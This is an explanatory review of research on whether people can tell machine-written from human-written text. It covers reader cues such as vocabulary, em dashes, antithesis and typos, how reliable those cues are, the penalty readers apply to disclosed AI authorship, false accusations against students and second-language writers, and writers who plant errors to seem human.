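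Selection explains more of the readers' success than the title of Russell's article suggests. To find four more readers, the researchers tested ten people who often used language models and had a professional background in editing or writing. Each candidate first judged five articles that most of the original five freelancers had misjudged. Five candidates got the required four or more right and went on to the rest of the first batch. Four of them then scored the 90% or more needed to join the panel.

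Six of the ten people with the right background did not qualify. Some may still have been good detectors, because the test was hard and had only five questions. A reader who could judge two-thirds of such articles correctly would fail it slightly more than half the time. But using ChatGPT often for writing does not make everyone a near-perfect detector. Russell and colleagues say they were looking for the upper limit of human ability, and their results are best read as an estimate of that limit.

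The scores on the first batch also partly reflect the screening, since readers had to pass it to join the panel. The other 240 articles are a fairer test, and the panel made its only error on one of them. This result is strong evidence that the five were skilled, but it is little help in estimating how common such people are.

Finally, the texts were fairly easy for a reader who knew what to look for. A model's habits can appear many more times in a 700-word article than in the 100-word passages that Milička's participants saw. The freelancers who guessed read the same long articles, so length probably helps only people who already recognise the habits. Every article was also written entirely by a human or entirely by the model, whereas Joos and colleagues found that LinkedIn users recognised only 43% of the posts that a model had reworked.

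Russell and colleagues used only models from 2024, which the companies have since replaced. The panel did well on text from o1-pro, which was new to all five readers, but reader 3's sharp drop in performance shows that a method that worked the month before can fail when the model changes.

### When the model has learned another style

In most of these tests, a model wrote in the general style its developers had given it. Fine-tuning can change that style by training the finished model further on chosen texts, such as one novelist's books, so that it writes more like them.

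Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, asked 250 crowd workers to judge whether people or machines had written short social media posts on divisive subjects such as Brexit and abortion. The workers were right 61.2% of the time when the machine posts came from ordinary GPT-4o, and 53.9% of the time when they came from a version the researchers had fine-tuned on 2,000 real tweets. The ordinary model filled its posts with emojis, while the fine-tuned one used them about as often as people do.

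For literary prose, the evidence concerns readers' preferences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had language models and 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers then compared human and machine passages blind, never judging their own work. When the models had only instructions and sample passages, the writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, the writers preferred the machine's passage 62% of the time.

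The researchers didn't ask the writers who had written each passage, so this is only indirect evidence about detection. But a reader who could easily spot a machine's clichés would probably have marked the passage down for them, as these readers did before the fine-tuning. When the researchers later revealed which passages were the machine's, several writers said the result had shaken their confidence, including one who had "always had faith that we would be able to discern something human".

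*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), an earlier article from the same project, reports that a leading detection program flagged 97% of the ordinary machine passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers liked passages less when the program rated them more likely to be machine-written. This link largely disappeared after fine-tuning.

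Neither of these experiments makes the most important comparison, because neither shows how people like Russell's five would do if asked to pick out fine-tuned text. Dawkins's crowd workers were weak detectors even before the fine-tuning, and Chakrabarty's writers were answering a different question. The record of Russell's five gives reasons for both doubt and hope. Reader 3 relied on one kind of clue and failed completely once a model's text no longer contained it, while readers 4 and 5 did as well on the disguised articles as on any others.

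Asking a model to hide its style is much less effective than fine-tuning it. When Joos and colleagues told a model not to sound like AI, participants recognised 44.6% of the resulting posts, compared with 38.7% of posts that a model had only been asked to refine.

### When writers have no reason to hide

In laboratory studies, researchers supply the texts and may disguise them more or less carefully than real writers do. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied text that people had submitted for their own purposes. They paid 250 people on two crowdsourcing websites to answer a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded their keystrokes, copying and pasting. Two raters read the answers and scored how likely it was that each person had used a language model.

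The raters did well. Of the people they suspected of using a model, 80% had either admitted it or copied and pasted in a way that suggested it. The other six showed neither sign, and the raters did not suspect 11 people who showed at least one.

The researchers could not confirm who really used a model, because they had no independent record and the checks could miss someone who retyped a machine's answer. Some answers were easy to suspect. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people flagged by the checks named a scientist, often Alan Turing, compared with one person among all the others. Xu and Malkin think the raters succeeded largely because respondents made little effort to hide their use of a model, and expect the method to stop working when respondents try to hide it.

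Their results also cast some doubt on studies that use crowd workers as judges. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Dawkins and colleagues recruited their participants, the checks flagged 84% of people who took the standard survey, compared with 8% on the rival site Prolific. Dawkins and colleagues discarded answers that looked unreliable, but some low scores in this field may still reflect people who barely read the texts or who asked a model for the answer.

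Writers who expect scrutiny may be harder to catch, though the evidence is thin. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of documents in which only one writer had seen a warning about AI detection. Asked which document was human-written, they chose the warned writer's in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. The researchers had predicted this, expecting warned writers to edit more carefully to sound human. But the warning might also have led some people to write more of the text themselves, in which case the judges were right to choose their documents.

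## The marks readers look for, and which of them are reliable

Readers who suspect that a machine wrote a text usually rely on a cue, a feature they take as evidence of who or what wrote it. Readers who are good at detection and readers who are bad at it often trust their cues with equal confidence, but the good ones rely on cues that are more common in machine-written text. Many popular cues are not, and some that work today were signs of human writing two years ago.

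### What practised readers say they look for

The fullest list of cues comes from Russell and colleagues, who tested five frequent users of language models and collected their written explanations. The researchers worked out categories from a sample of the explanations, then had GPT-4o sort all 1,500 into them. An explanation can belong to several categories, and the share of explanations in each category includes those for wrong answers.

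| Reason | Share of explanations | What the readers took as a sign of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Pet words, needlessly elaborate wording |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Patterns such as "not only … but also", lists of three |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No mistakes |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without humour or surprise |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound alike |
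| Clarity | 19.5% | Over-explaining, irrelevant detail |
| Formatting | 15.0% | Paragraphs of equal length, bold lists |
| Conclusions | 13.1% | Cheerful endings that summarise the article |
| Formality | 12.3% | No contractions, slang or filler words |
| Names and titles | 11.7% | Stock names, the same title for everyone |
| Tone | 9.3% | Always neutral or positive |
| Introductions | 7.3% | Generic openings, scene-setting |
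| Factual accuracy | 7.2% | False or inconsistent claims |
| Topics | 3.1% | Avoidance of dark or adult subjects |
| Other | 2.6% | A general impression |

The shares show what readers mentioned, which may differ from what swayed them. They also varied with how the text was produced. Readers mentioned vocabulary in 57.1% of the correct explanations for OpenAI's o1-pro, but in 42.3% once the researchers had told the model which words to avoid. When GPT-4o reworded its own articles sentence by sentence, mentions of its favoured words rose from 69.8% to 88%, perhaps because each rewording could add more of them.

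### What a single cue is worth

A cue's value depends on how common it is in both machine-written and human text. Its likelihood ratio is the share of machine-written texts that contain it divided by the share of human texts that do. If a cue appears in 60% of machine texts and 20% of human ones, the ratio is 60/20 = 3, so finding the cue triples the odds that a machine wrote the text. These figures and all those in the table below are invented.

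If one text in five is machine-written, the odds that a text came from a machine are 1 to 4 before reading. Finding the mark raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so a text with the mark is still more likely to be human. The mark is missing from 40% of machine texts and 80% of human ones, so its absence halves the original odds to 1 to 8, a probability of 11%.

The ratio falls to 1 if either side changes its habits.

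| Invented situation | Machine texts with the mark | Human texts with the mark | Ratio | Chance that a marked text is machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| People take up the mark | 60% | 45% | 1.3 | 25% |
| Developers train it out of the models | 25% | 20% | 1.25 | 24% |
| Both sides use it equally | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% |

A reader who finds two independent marks, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, can multiply them to get 9. But marks of machine text are rarely independent, because the same tuning produces many of them. A text that contains "tapestry" is probably more likely to contain "testament" as well, so a reader who multiplies their ratios counts much of the evidence twice.

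The phrase "rather than" has similarly become a weaker sign of machine writing. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 language technology papers from 2019 and had them write the rest. GPT-6-sol used the phrase in all 200 papers and the human authors used it in 60, a ratio of 3.3. When the researchers repeated this with 200 papers from 2026, GPT-6-sol again used it every time, but the phrase also appeared in 187 of the published papers, and the ratio fell to 1.07.

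Many authors in 2026 probably wrote with a model's help, so the figures can't show how far people's own habits have changed. Either way, a single "rather than" in a current paper is almost no evidence of who or what wrote it. The phrase's frequency is a little more useful, since GPT-6-sol used it 2.24 times per thousand words and the 2026 papers used it 1.06 times.

### Favoured words

Vocabulary is the cue that readers mention most, and it works best for people who know which words to look for. Russell's five readers listed many words, including "testament", "crucial", "vibrant", "tapestry" and "delve". They also noticed that human journalists tend to write "says", while models tend to use "notes" or "explains". The freelancers who did no better than guessing treated any fancy or uncommon word as suspicious.

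Relying on a list of specific words can also mislead readers. When the five readers wrongly flagged a human-written article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used "delve" or "crucial". People used these words before language models did, although some writers now avoid them.

A vaguer sense that the wording is off seems to be much less reliable. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers guessed whether a person or a machine had translated a literary text. They cited word choice most often, in 8 of 17 correct guesses and 9 of 13 wrong ones. Readers called the wording "awkward" when they guessed right and "generic" or "weird" when they guessed wrong. Counts from only 30 guesses are rough, but they give no reason to trust a general feeling about words.

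### Sentence patterns

Readers complain most about antithesis, which sets a claim against something the writer rejects, as in "it's not just this, it's this". Russell's readers named both antithesis and lists of three.

Zamaraeva and colleagues measured several forms of antithesis in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per thousand words. "X, not Y" rose from 0.049 to 0.201, but the true rise is nearer tenfold because many of the 2019 matches were false. "Not only X but Y", which readers often cite, rose only from 0.079 to 0.119. Readers of research papers who look only for "not only X but Y" will therefore miss the forms that have grown most.

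The habit also varies by model. GPT-4o used "rather than" no more often than human authors did in 2019, so the phrase did not help identify that model's text. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 used it in nearly every paper, though less often than GPT-6-sol did. GPT-6-sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 added more "X, not Y" constructions when they revised their drafts after a critical review. On the wider web, GPT-6 Astra corrects or rejects an alternative about 12 times as often as human authors did before ChatGPT, according to an industry study by Druck and colleagues (2026) that Zamaraeva and colleagues cite.

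Antithesis is also ordinary English. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 examples of "rather than" without knowing where each came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses and about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, but seldom agreed on which. The annoying ones tended to disparage the rejected alternative, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". A contrast with something nobody would defend may be a better sign of a machine than the phrase itself, though the researchers tested whether it was annoying, not whether it identifies machine text.

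Even skilled readers can overlook these patterns. The only article that fooled Russell's panel was o1-pro's piece about the search for a hidden planet. In it, an astronomer says, "This isn't just another telescope", and then explains what it is. The three readers who focused most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few clues to call it machine-written.

### Dashes

The em dash is now perhaps the best-known mark of machine text. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) suggests a reason for this. Most keyboards have no em dash key, so a person has to use a shortcut, a menu or an autocorrect rule, whereas a model produces the mark as easily as a comma.

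Russell's readers, working around the end of 2024, thought by contrast that machine text avoided dashes, and one took a mixture of "dashes, brackets, quotes" as evidence of a human author. The article about the hidden planet contains at least eight em dashes, which would probably make many readers today suspect that a machine wrote it.

Em dashes are better evidence of machine writing for some models than for others. *The Last Fingerprint* tested twelve models instructed to avoid formatting symbols. GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per thousand words, while Meta's Llama models used none. Some models kept producing them even when told not to. A text without em dashes could therefore come from a Llama model. Frequent em dashes could also come from a person who has always liked them.

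Human writing may also be changing. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* reports that em dashes became more common in medical preprints as language models spread. Some researchers presumably used a model to write or edit their preprints, so a dash is weak evidence about who did the research or most of the writing. In the translation study, readers who relied on common beliefs about machines, including that the em dash is "a classic sign of AI", did no better than chance.

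### Endings, details and names

Machine-written articles tend to end with a summary and hope for a better future, while human journalists more often stop without either. One of Russell's readers thought "Hello, AI" on reaching the end of a GPT-4o article and finding a "testament" that served as "a beacon of hope and inspiration". This cue is useful for articles but probably less so for student essays, because many teachers ask for a conclusion that restates the argument.

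Lack of specific detail is one of the most general signs. Wang and colleagues found it across nine languages. Human texts included specific people, places, dates, figures and links to sources, while machine texts made general statements with little support. Machine texts in Arabic, Japanese, Hindi, Kazakh and Chinese also lacked the cultural and religious references that native speakers expected. Weaker models sometimes slipped into another language, such as Chinese or Korean in the middle of a Japanese answer.

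Better instructions remove some of these signs. When annotators asked for concrete detail, machine versions of Kazakh Wikipedia articles gained names and dates, although cultural detail was still hard to produce. Newly generated Arabic tweets dealt with everyday feelings, but readers could still recognize them by their irrelevant hashtags and misplaced optimism. Machine-written Chinese student essays still used the sequence "firstly, then, moreover, finally", and machine-written reviews of research papers stayed much the same length.

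Readers who take specific detail as proof of a human author can be fooled, as language models sometimes were in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen models judged one another's texts and explained their decisions. They associated structured, generic writing with machines, and specific detail sometimes led them to take machine text for human. Text from the 2026 models was generally harder for them to identify than older text.

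Detail is better evidence when a reader can check it. One of Russell's readers noticed that a GPT-4o text gave "quad axel" as another name for a backflip, which it isn't. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) gives the example of a technical passage by an older model, BLOOMZ, that describes a system of two servers in which one is both the server and the client. A person can make such mistakes too, but a suspicious reader can ask the author about a specific error.

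Invented names were once a very strong cue. Of the articles that Russell and colleagues generated, 63.3% of GPT-4o's and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah, surely a far higher share than in human journalism. Only one of the five readers noticed. The cue largely disappeared with o1-pro, which quoted real people. Another cue took its place, as the disguised articles gave people titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human journalists do.

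### Tone

Russell's readers described machine prose as consistently neutral or positive. The less experienced freelancers attributed any neutral article to a machine, so they misjudged many articles by human journalists, whom newspapers train to sound neutral.

Readers disagree about what machine writing sounds like. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed school and university students in Vermont and collected 11,882 tags that editors of the English Wikipedia had placed on suspected machine text. The students thought machine writing was neutral and had no opinions. One described text that "doesn't seem like a person who cares about the issue". The Wikipedia editors instead complained of promotional language and text that was "too enthusiastic".

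Morgenstern and colleagues argue that both groups were reacting to writing that did not suit its setting. Students expect a classmate to express feelings about a subject, while encyclopedia editors expect an article to be neutral. Many of the reasons contained words like "too" and "overly", which suggests that people objected to an excess of a quality rather than the quality itself. The same mild, positive voice might seem flat in a chat between friends and gushing in an encyclopedia, so both groups could be right about the text they read.

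The researchers did not check whether any of the accusations were correct. Their Wikipedia evidence comes mostly from three editors, who placed 70% of the tags. The share of editors' reasons that named any feature of the text fell from about 80% in December 2025 to under 20% in September 2026, as editors increasingly just linked to a shared guide or noticeboard.

New employees, people writing in a second language and students new to formal prose can also misjudge the tone a setting calls for, so a reader who treats an unsuitable tone as a sign of machine writing will wrongly accuse some of them of using a machine.

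### Text that seems more human than human

Readers can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022; journal version 2023) provides the best evidence. Its six experiments used short online profiles of Airbnb hosts, OkCupid daters and Guru.com freelancers.

Jakesch and colleagues generated the machine versions with GPT-2 for Airbnb and GPT-3 for the other two, after fine-tuning each model on tens of thousands of real profiles from the same site. Participants in the main experiments rated 12 or 16 profiles each, half of them machine-written. They were right 50–52% of the time, and neither a $3 bonus for high scores nor feedback after each answer improved their accuracy.

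Feedback did help when Milička and colleagues tested readers on passages by GPT-4o. This is probably because GPT-4o has a style that readers can learn, while Jakesch's models had been trained to write like Airbnb hosts.

Participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would explain, so they must have shared some beliefs. To find these beliefs, the researchers compared features of the profiles with participants' judgments and then with whether a machine had written each profile. A separate group of 1,300 people marked which profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. The table shows how each feature changed the odds that readers suspected a machine and the odds that a machine had written the profile.

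| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers suspected a machine | Odds that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% |
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Conversational words | −5% | −10% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Rare pairs of words | +4% | −33% |

Participants relied too little on the useful cues and misread others. A rule that labeled a profile machine-written whenever at least a third of the people marking it found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, more often than participants who judged directly whether a profile was machine-written. Participants also trusted profiles that used "I" or mentioned family, although neither feature was significantly more common in the human profiles.

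Jakesch and colleagues then tested whether a machine could exploit these beliefs. They trained programs to predict which profiles participants would think human, but the programs were right only about 58% of the time on new profiles. The researchers then generated many profiles, kept the fifth that scored as most human and showed participants a sample of those. Participants judged 65.7% of them human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written, and the researchers called the generated text "more human than human". For generated freelancer profiles, the figure reached 71%.

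Nobody rewrote these profiles or made the models more capable. The researchers only chose among ordinary outputs.

These findings date from 2022, and some of the cues may be more or less reliable now. *Can Humans Detect AI?* cites later research in which machine text typically has fewer first-person pronouns than human writing and often avoids contractions. So "I" may now be slight evidence of a human author when the alternative is a chatbot writing in its default style. Readers still treat it that way. In *A moral Turing test*, people relied on first-person wording when they judged who had written a moral opinion. But a chatbot can write in the first person if asked.

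Jakesch and colleagues suggested that developers give their models a recognisable "accent", so that people could again rely on intuition to identify machine-written text. Tuning has since accidentally given many models something similar, but it changes from one version to the next and most readers have not learned it.

### How readers changed their minds about errors

Jakesch's participants were slightly less likely to think a person had written a text if it contained grammatical mistakes. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), an article about the same research, lists correct grammar among the features that people wrongly took as signs of a human author. By 2025, however, the five skilled readers in Russell's study took flawless grammar as a sign of a machine and small mistakes as a sign of a person.

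The change has been uneven. Asked for their reasons, some participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study took errors as signs of a poor machine and others as signs of a fallible human, as readers had in Clark and colleagues' earlier experiments. The less experienced freelancers in Russell's study still thought people were more likely than machines to write grammatically. In Morgenstern's 2026 survey, one student said that machine writing "often has foolish and simple mistakes" and another that it "doesnt have any spelling/grammar mistakes". A third described its grammar as "extremely formal" and also mentioned "errors in grammar".

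Both beliefs are reasonable guesses from different experiences of machines. People who knew clumsy chatbots and garbled translations expected computers to write badly. Early language models gave this expectation some support, since their text was more often nonsensical and repetitive, and readers may have put bad grammar in the same category. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, millions of people began to read clean machine prose every day, and many used the same tools to correct their own writing. The idea that machines make no mistakes then fitted their experience better. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no study has followed the same readers through this period.

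The new belief affects people who write well. In the Vermont survey, a student said that if someone's writing "is too good people will get skeptical". Creo and Ranganath report that some students now add typos because they fear being falsely accused.

### Whether machine text really has fewer errors

The evidence suggests that mistakes are a sign of human authorship, and that they already were when readers believed the opposite. In Jakesch's experiments, people found grammatical problems in 14.8% of the machine profiles and 19.6% of the human ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.76, so a mistake should have lowered the odds that a profile was machine-written by about a quarter. The difference was small partly because the models had learned from real profiles, which contained mistakes. Wang and colleagues also listed typos and grammatical errors among the marks of human text.

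Reviews of research papers provide a larger record of ordinary human mistakes. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, studied reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. Spelling checkers mishandled the mathematical notation, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to count typos, misspellings and wrong plurals. The count fell from 7.79 per thousand words in 2017 to 5.54 in 2024. The share of reviews with no errors rose from 31.4% in 2023 to 37.8% in 2024.

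That last jump fits the spread of ChatGPT, because reviewers for the 2023 conference wrote in the autumn of 2022, just before its release. If reviews written or polished with a model never contained an error and nothing else had changed, about 9% of the reviewers who would otherwise have left a mistake would have used a model. But errors had been declining since 2017, long before reviewers could have used one this way. Kim and colleagues call their results "very soft evidence" and note that better spelling checkers could also explain them.

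Almost a third of the reviews (31.4%) had no errors even before ChatGPT. If machine text were always error-free, a machine-written review would be 1/0.314, or 3.2, times as likely as a human one to have no errors. If one review in five were machine-written, the probability that an error-free review came from a machine would then be at most 44%. A teacher who treated perfect spelling as proof of machine authorship would wrongly flag roughly a third of human reviews like these.

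How strongly flawless grammar suggests machine writing depends on the text's length and editing. Few people can write ten pages without a slip, so a long, flawless first draft is stronger evidence than a flawless paragraph. Editors correct nearly everything in published journalism, so clean grammar there should mean very little, although Russell's readers mentioned grammar and punctuation in a quarter of their explanations.

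In some kinds of text, mistakes may still point to a machine. Readers of the literary translations cited poor grammar or sentence flow, such as sentences that broke off, in 7 of their 17 correct guesses and 4 of their 13 wrong ones. A translation program can carry over the structure of the original language, which may look like carelessness. Readers who judged by emotional tone were mostly wrong. They called the human translator's work "flat" and "mechanical" and took it for the machine's.

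## Why writers add errors on purpose, and what they do

Writers who add typos on purpose are usually trying to avoid losing readers' respect. Readers think less of a text and its author when they are told that a machine wrote it, an effect researchers call the disclosure penalty. Some readers also judge writers more harshly on suspicion alone, so this can happen even to people who never used a language model.

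### What readers hold against machine-written text

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and to rate its sender. The scenarios covered private life and work, close contacts and strangers. The researchers told some participants that the sender had written every word, others that a model had generated the message, and others that either was possible. They told the rest nothing about AI, as in everyday life.

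Participants who knew that a model had generated the message judged the sender much more harshly. Those who weren't told how it was written judged the sender as favorably as those who knew that a person had written it. Even participants reminded about AI gave the sender more credit than seemed warranted.

Zhu and Molnar's standard for what is warranted is a weighted average:

I_U = p_H × I_H + p_AI × I_AI

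I_H is a reader's impression of someone known to have written the message, I_AI is the impression of someone known to have used a model, and p_H and p_AI are the probabilities the reader gives to each case. Suppose I_H is 6 and I_AI is 4 on a seven-point scale (invented figures). A reader who sees a 46% chance that a model wrote the message should then rate the sender about 5.1. The 46% is the share of participants who said they had used a model for messages in the previous two weeks. Participants who heard nothing about AI rated the sender as though nobody else used a model. The comparison overstates their error a little, because people who use a model for some messages still write others alone, so the chance that a model wrote any one email is probably well below 46%.

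The published version (2026) covers two experiments with more than 1,300 participants. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, Molnar reports that participants who knew AI had written a message called the sender "lazy" or "insincere", while those who thought a person had written the same text used words like "genuine" and "thoughtful". People who used AI at least every other day judged its use slightly less harshly when they knew about it, but they were no quicker to suspect it.

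Labels also change how people judge literature. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 retold the story in 30 of those styles, and 556 people chose which of two passages better fitted the named style. Without labels, they chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time with correct labels, and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped so that it carried Queneau's name.

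Swapping the labels shifted about 14 choices in every 100. Part of that shift may come from respect for Queneau, since the human label named a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, but only with language models as judges. In the main test, swapping the labels shifted the choices of 13 models by 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for people, which should worry anyone whose work a model scores before a person reads it.

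The largest body of evidence comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026). Across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, people rated creative writing lower, and found it less authentic, when they believed that a model had written it or had helped a human author. Several attempts to reduce the penalty failed. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports an average drop of 6.2%, which is small but real. The penalty looks larger for personal messages, where the effort is part of the point. Zhu and Molnar cite an earlier experiment in which people were less willing to forgive someone who had used AI to write an apology. They minded less if the AI had only translated it or corrected the grammar.

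### How often readers suspect a machine unprompted

Planting a typo in an email seems pointless if readers hardly ever suspect that a machine wrote it. Molnar expects more suspicion in some other settings, most obviously universities. Online book reviews show readers suspecting machine writing without being asked to look for it.

For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia collected 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026 and used a language model to find those that accused a book of being machine-written. The model found 38, or 4.4%. Thirteen of these were among the 37 critical reviews of books about generative AI. In the other seven categories, the share ranged from 0.8% for American history to 5.7% for gardening. The share among all reviews is probably much lower, because the sample included only critical reviews, mostly ones that Amazon's customers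 had voted helpful.

At least two accusations of AI use were false. One reviewer complained in 2024 that most of a book was "AI generated", and another wrote in 2025 that another book read as if copied from ChatGPT. The books dated from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Dibia concludes that some reviewers now use "AI-generated" to mean formulaic.

On a second reading, 36 of the 38 reviews contained an accusation. Eight pointed to the style of the prose, seven to shallow content, and seven gave no evidence. Four cited poor writing, such as bad grammar or sloppy editing, and a planted typo probably would not have reassured those reviewers. Some gardening reviewers had stronger evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or photographs of the wrong plants.

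Dibia could not detect any commercial harm. Accused books had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the others. However, the sample included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the list.

In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after allegations that AI had written part of it, although its author denied personally using AI. Dupré's *New York Times Accused of Running AI-Generated Article* describes a similar controversy over a personal essay in the newspaper's "Modern Love" column, where nobody has proved the accusation. Such accusations are rare, but they are hard to disprove and can ruin a professional writer. Most people would take some trouble to avoid the risk.

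### Who gets accused, and what it costs

Suspicion of AI use seems to hurt writers in smaller ways too. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed participants press releases next to the names and photographs of invented freelancers. Participants who suspected a freelancer of using AI rated the writing lower and said they were less likely to hire that person, whoever the freelancer appeared to be.

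The participants formed these suspicions themselves, so causation may partly run in the other direction. Someone who finds a press release dull may then decide that a machine wrote it.

Kadoma and colleagues also tested whether participants suspected some groups more than others. They found some evidence that participants suspected men more than women, and freelancers with East or Southeast Asian names more than those with white American names. The researchers had expected both results because they thought people associate men with technology and assume that foreigners need help with English. The study found no sign that suspicion, once it arose, hurt one group more than another.

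Much of the evidence about second-language writers concerns detection software, whose flags often start the accusation. Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems*, describes a test of seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of the essays machine-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The flagged essays tended to use more predictable wording, which some detectors treat as a sign of machine writing.

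That test is several years old, and newer programs may behave differently. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three families of detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) still lists a plainer vocabulary, simpler sentences and more repetition as traits that second-language writing shares with machine text. The point about vocabulary may be out of date, since Shan, Lee and Hao found that recent models use a more varied vocabulary than people do.

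Some institutions have relied too heavily on AI-detection software, whatever its current error rate. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, discusses four cases of students accused of AI misconduct, which the student ombudsman for England and Wales published in July 2025. Three of the students were international or second-language students, and the ombudsman upheld or partly upheld three of the complaints. In one case, the university had never considered whether its detector might work less well on non-native speakers' writing.

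Other groups also report false accusations, though the evidence is weaker. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) discusses claims that detectors disproportionately flag autistic people. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI on an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey can't establish that each accusation was false, but this limitation seems unlikely to explain the difference between groups.

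Far more people fear being accused of using AI than are accused. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) covers a YouGov poll in which three-quarters of British students who use AI felt stressed about being wrongly flagged. In Packback's *Student Survey Report*, nearly three in four of almost 700 college students were at least moderately concerned about a false accusation. Both surveys come from companies that sell services to education, but students who have never used AI report the same worry, including one quoted in The Decoder who described "constant worry that my work will flag AI detection".

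### Four practices that headlines run together

Press reports of deliberate mistakes often describe other changes to writing. The headline of Pal (2026) is *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, but the summary below it describes writers changing their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation. The reported cases are easier to judge when sorted into four practices: leaving accidental errors in, planting errors, avoiding features that readers associate with machines, and adding odd personal detail.

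**Leaving errors in** takes the least effort. Garrett Marcy, a financial account coordinator in Florida, uses AI to help write text and leaves in any accidental typos he notices. Marcy was one of several anxious writers Te-Ping Chen interviewed for the Wall Street Journal article *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn’t Use AI*, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

An error left in a text is deliberate only if the writer noticed it, and readers can't tell whether the writer did. In The Atlantic's *The Typo Vibe Shift* (2026), Michael Waters describes a post in which the singer Zara Larsson defended a remark that had angered Taylor Swift's fans. The post contained at least two typos, including one in the word "physical". People sometimes take such slips as proof of sincerity, but Larsson may have been typing fast.

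**Planting errors** means adding mistakes on purpose. According to Waters, some job applicants now add typos to their cover letters to show that they wrote them. Andy O'Bryan, who co-founded an online group for entrepreneurs interested in AI, told Chen about blog posts with a single mistake in the middle of a perfect paragraph. He believes people are adding these mistakes to text that a model wrote, and thinks they should "try harder".

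The practice is common enough to parody. Jessye McGarry wrote an article for the humour site Clickhole that was full of typos and pleas to believe that a human wrote it. McGarry had to undo the computer's autocorrection to keep one of the misspellings. The equivalent errors in Chinese are wrong characters, scrambled word order and missing subjects, along with some swearing, according to a tongue-in-cheek article by 程 (2026), *为了去AI味，人类开始主动写烂文章了……* (roughly, "To get rid of the taste of AI, people have begun to write badly on purpose").

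Writers can **avoid machine-like features** without making errors. Sean Chou, who co-founded an AI company in Chicago, drafts LinkedIn posts with a model and then replaces each em dash with two hyphens, hoping they will look handmade. The editor behind *Dine ’n em-dash* admits to replacing a well-placed em dash with a comma so that suspicious readers would not complain. 程 describes people who give up dashes, colons and the Chinese form of "not X but Y", and who rush through a paragraph without a pause to sound excited.

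Sarah Suzuki Harvard, a copywriter in Brooklyn, goes further. Harvard told Chen about using "aggressively casual language", such as "hey yo, for real", and scattering exclamation marks, which "feels so icky". These choices make the writing less polished without adding mistakes in the ordinary sense, and they change the writer's voice far more than a misspelled word would.

Some writers **add odd personal details** that a model would be unlikely to suggest. Ryan Johnson, a financial adviser in Michigan, fills blog posts with obscure quotations from the television comedy *The Office*. Johnson drafted posts with ChatGPT for a while but stopped because they had begun to sound like everyone else's. People still write to ask whether a machine wrote the posts.

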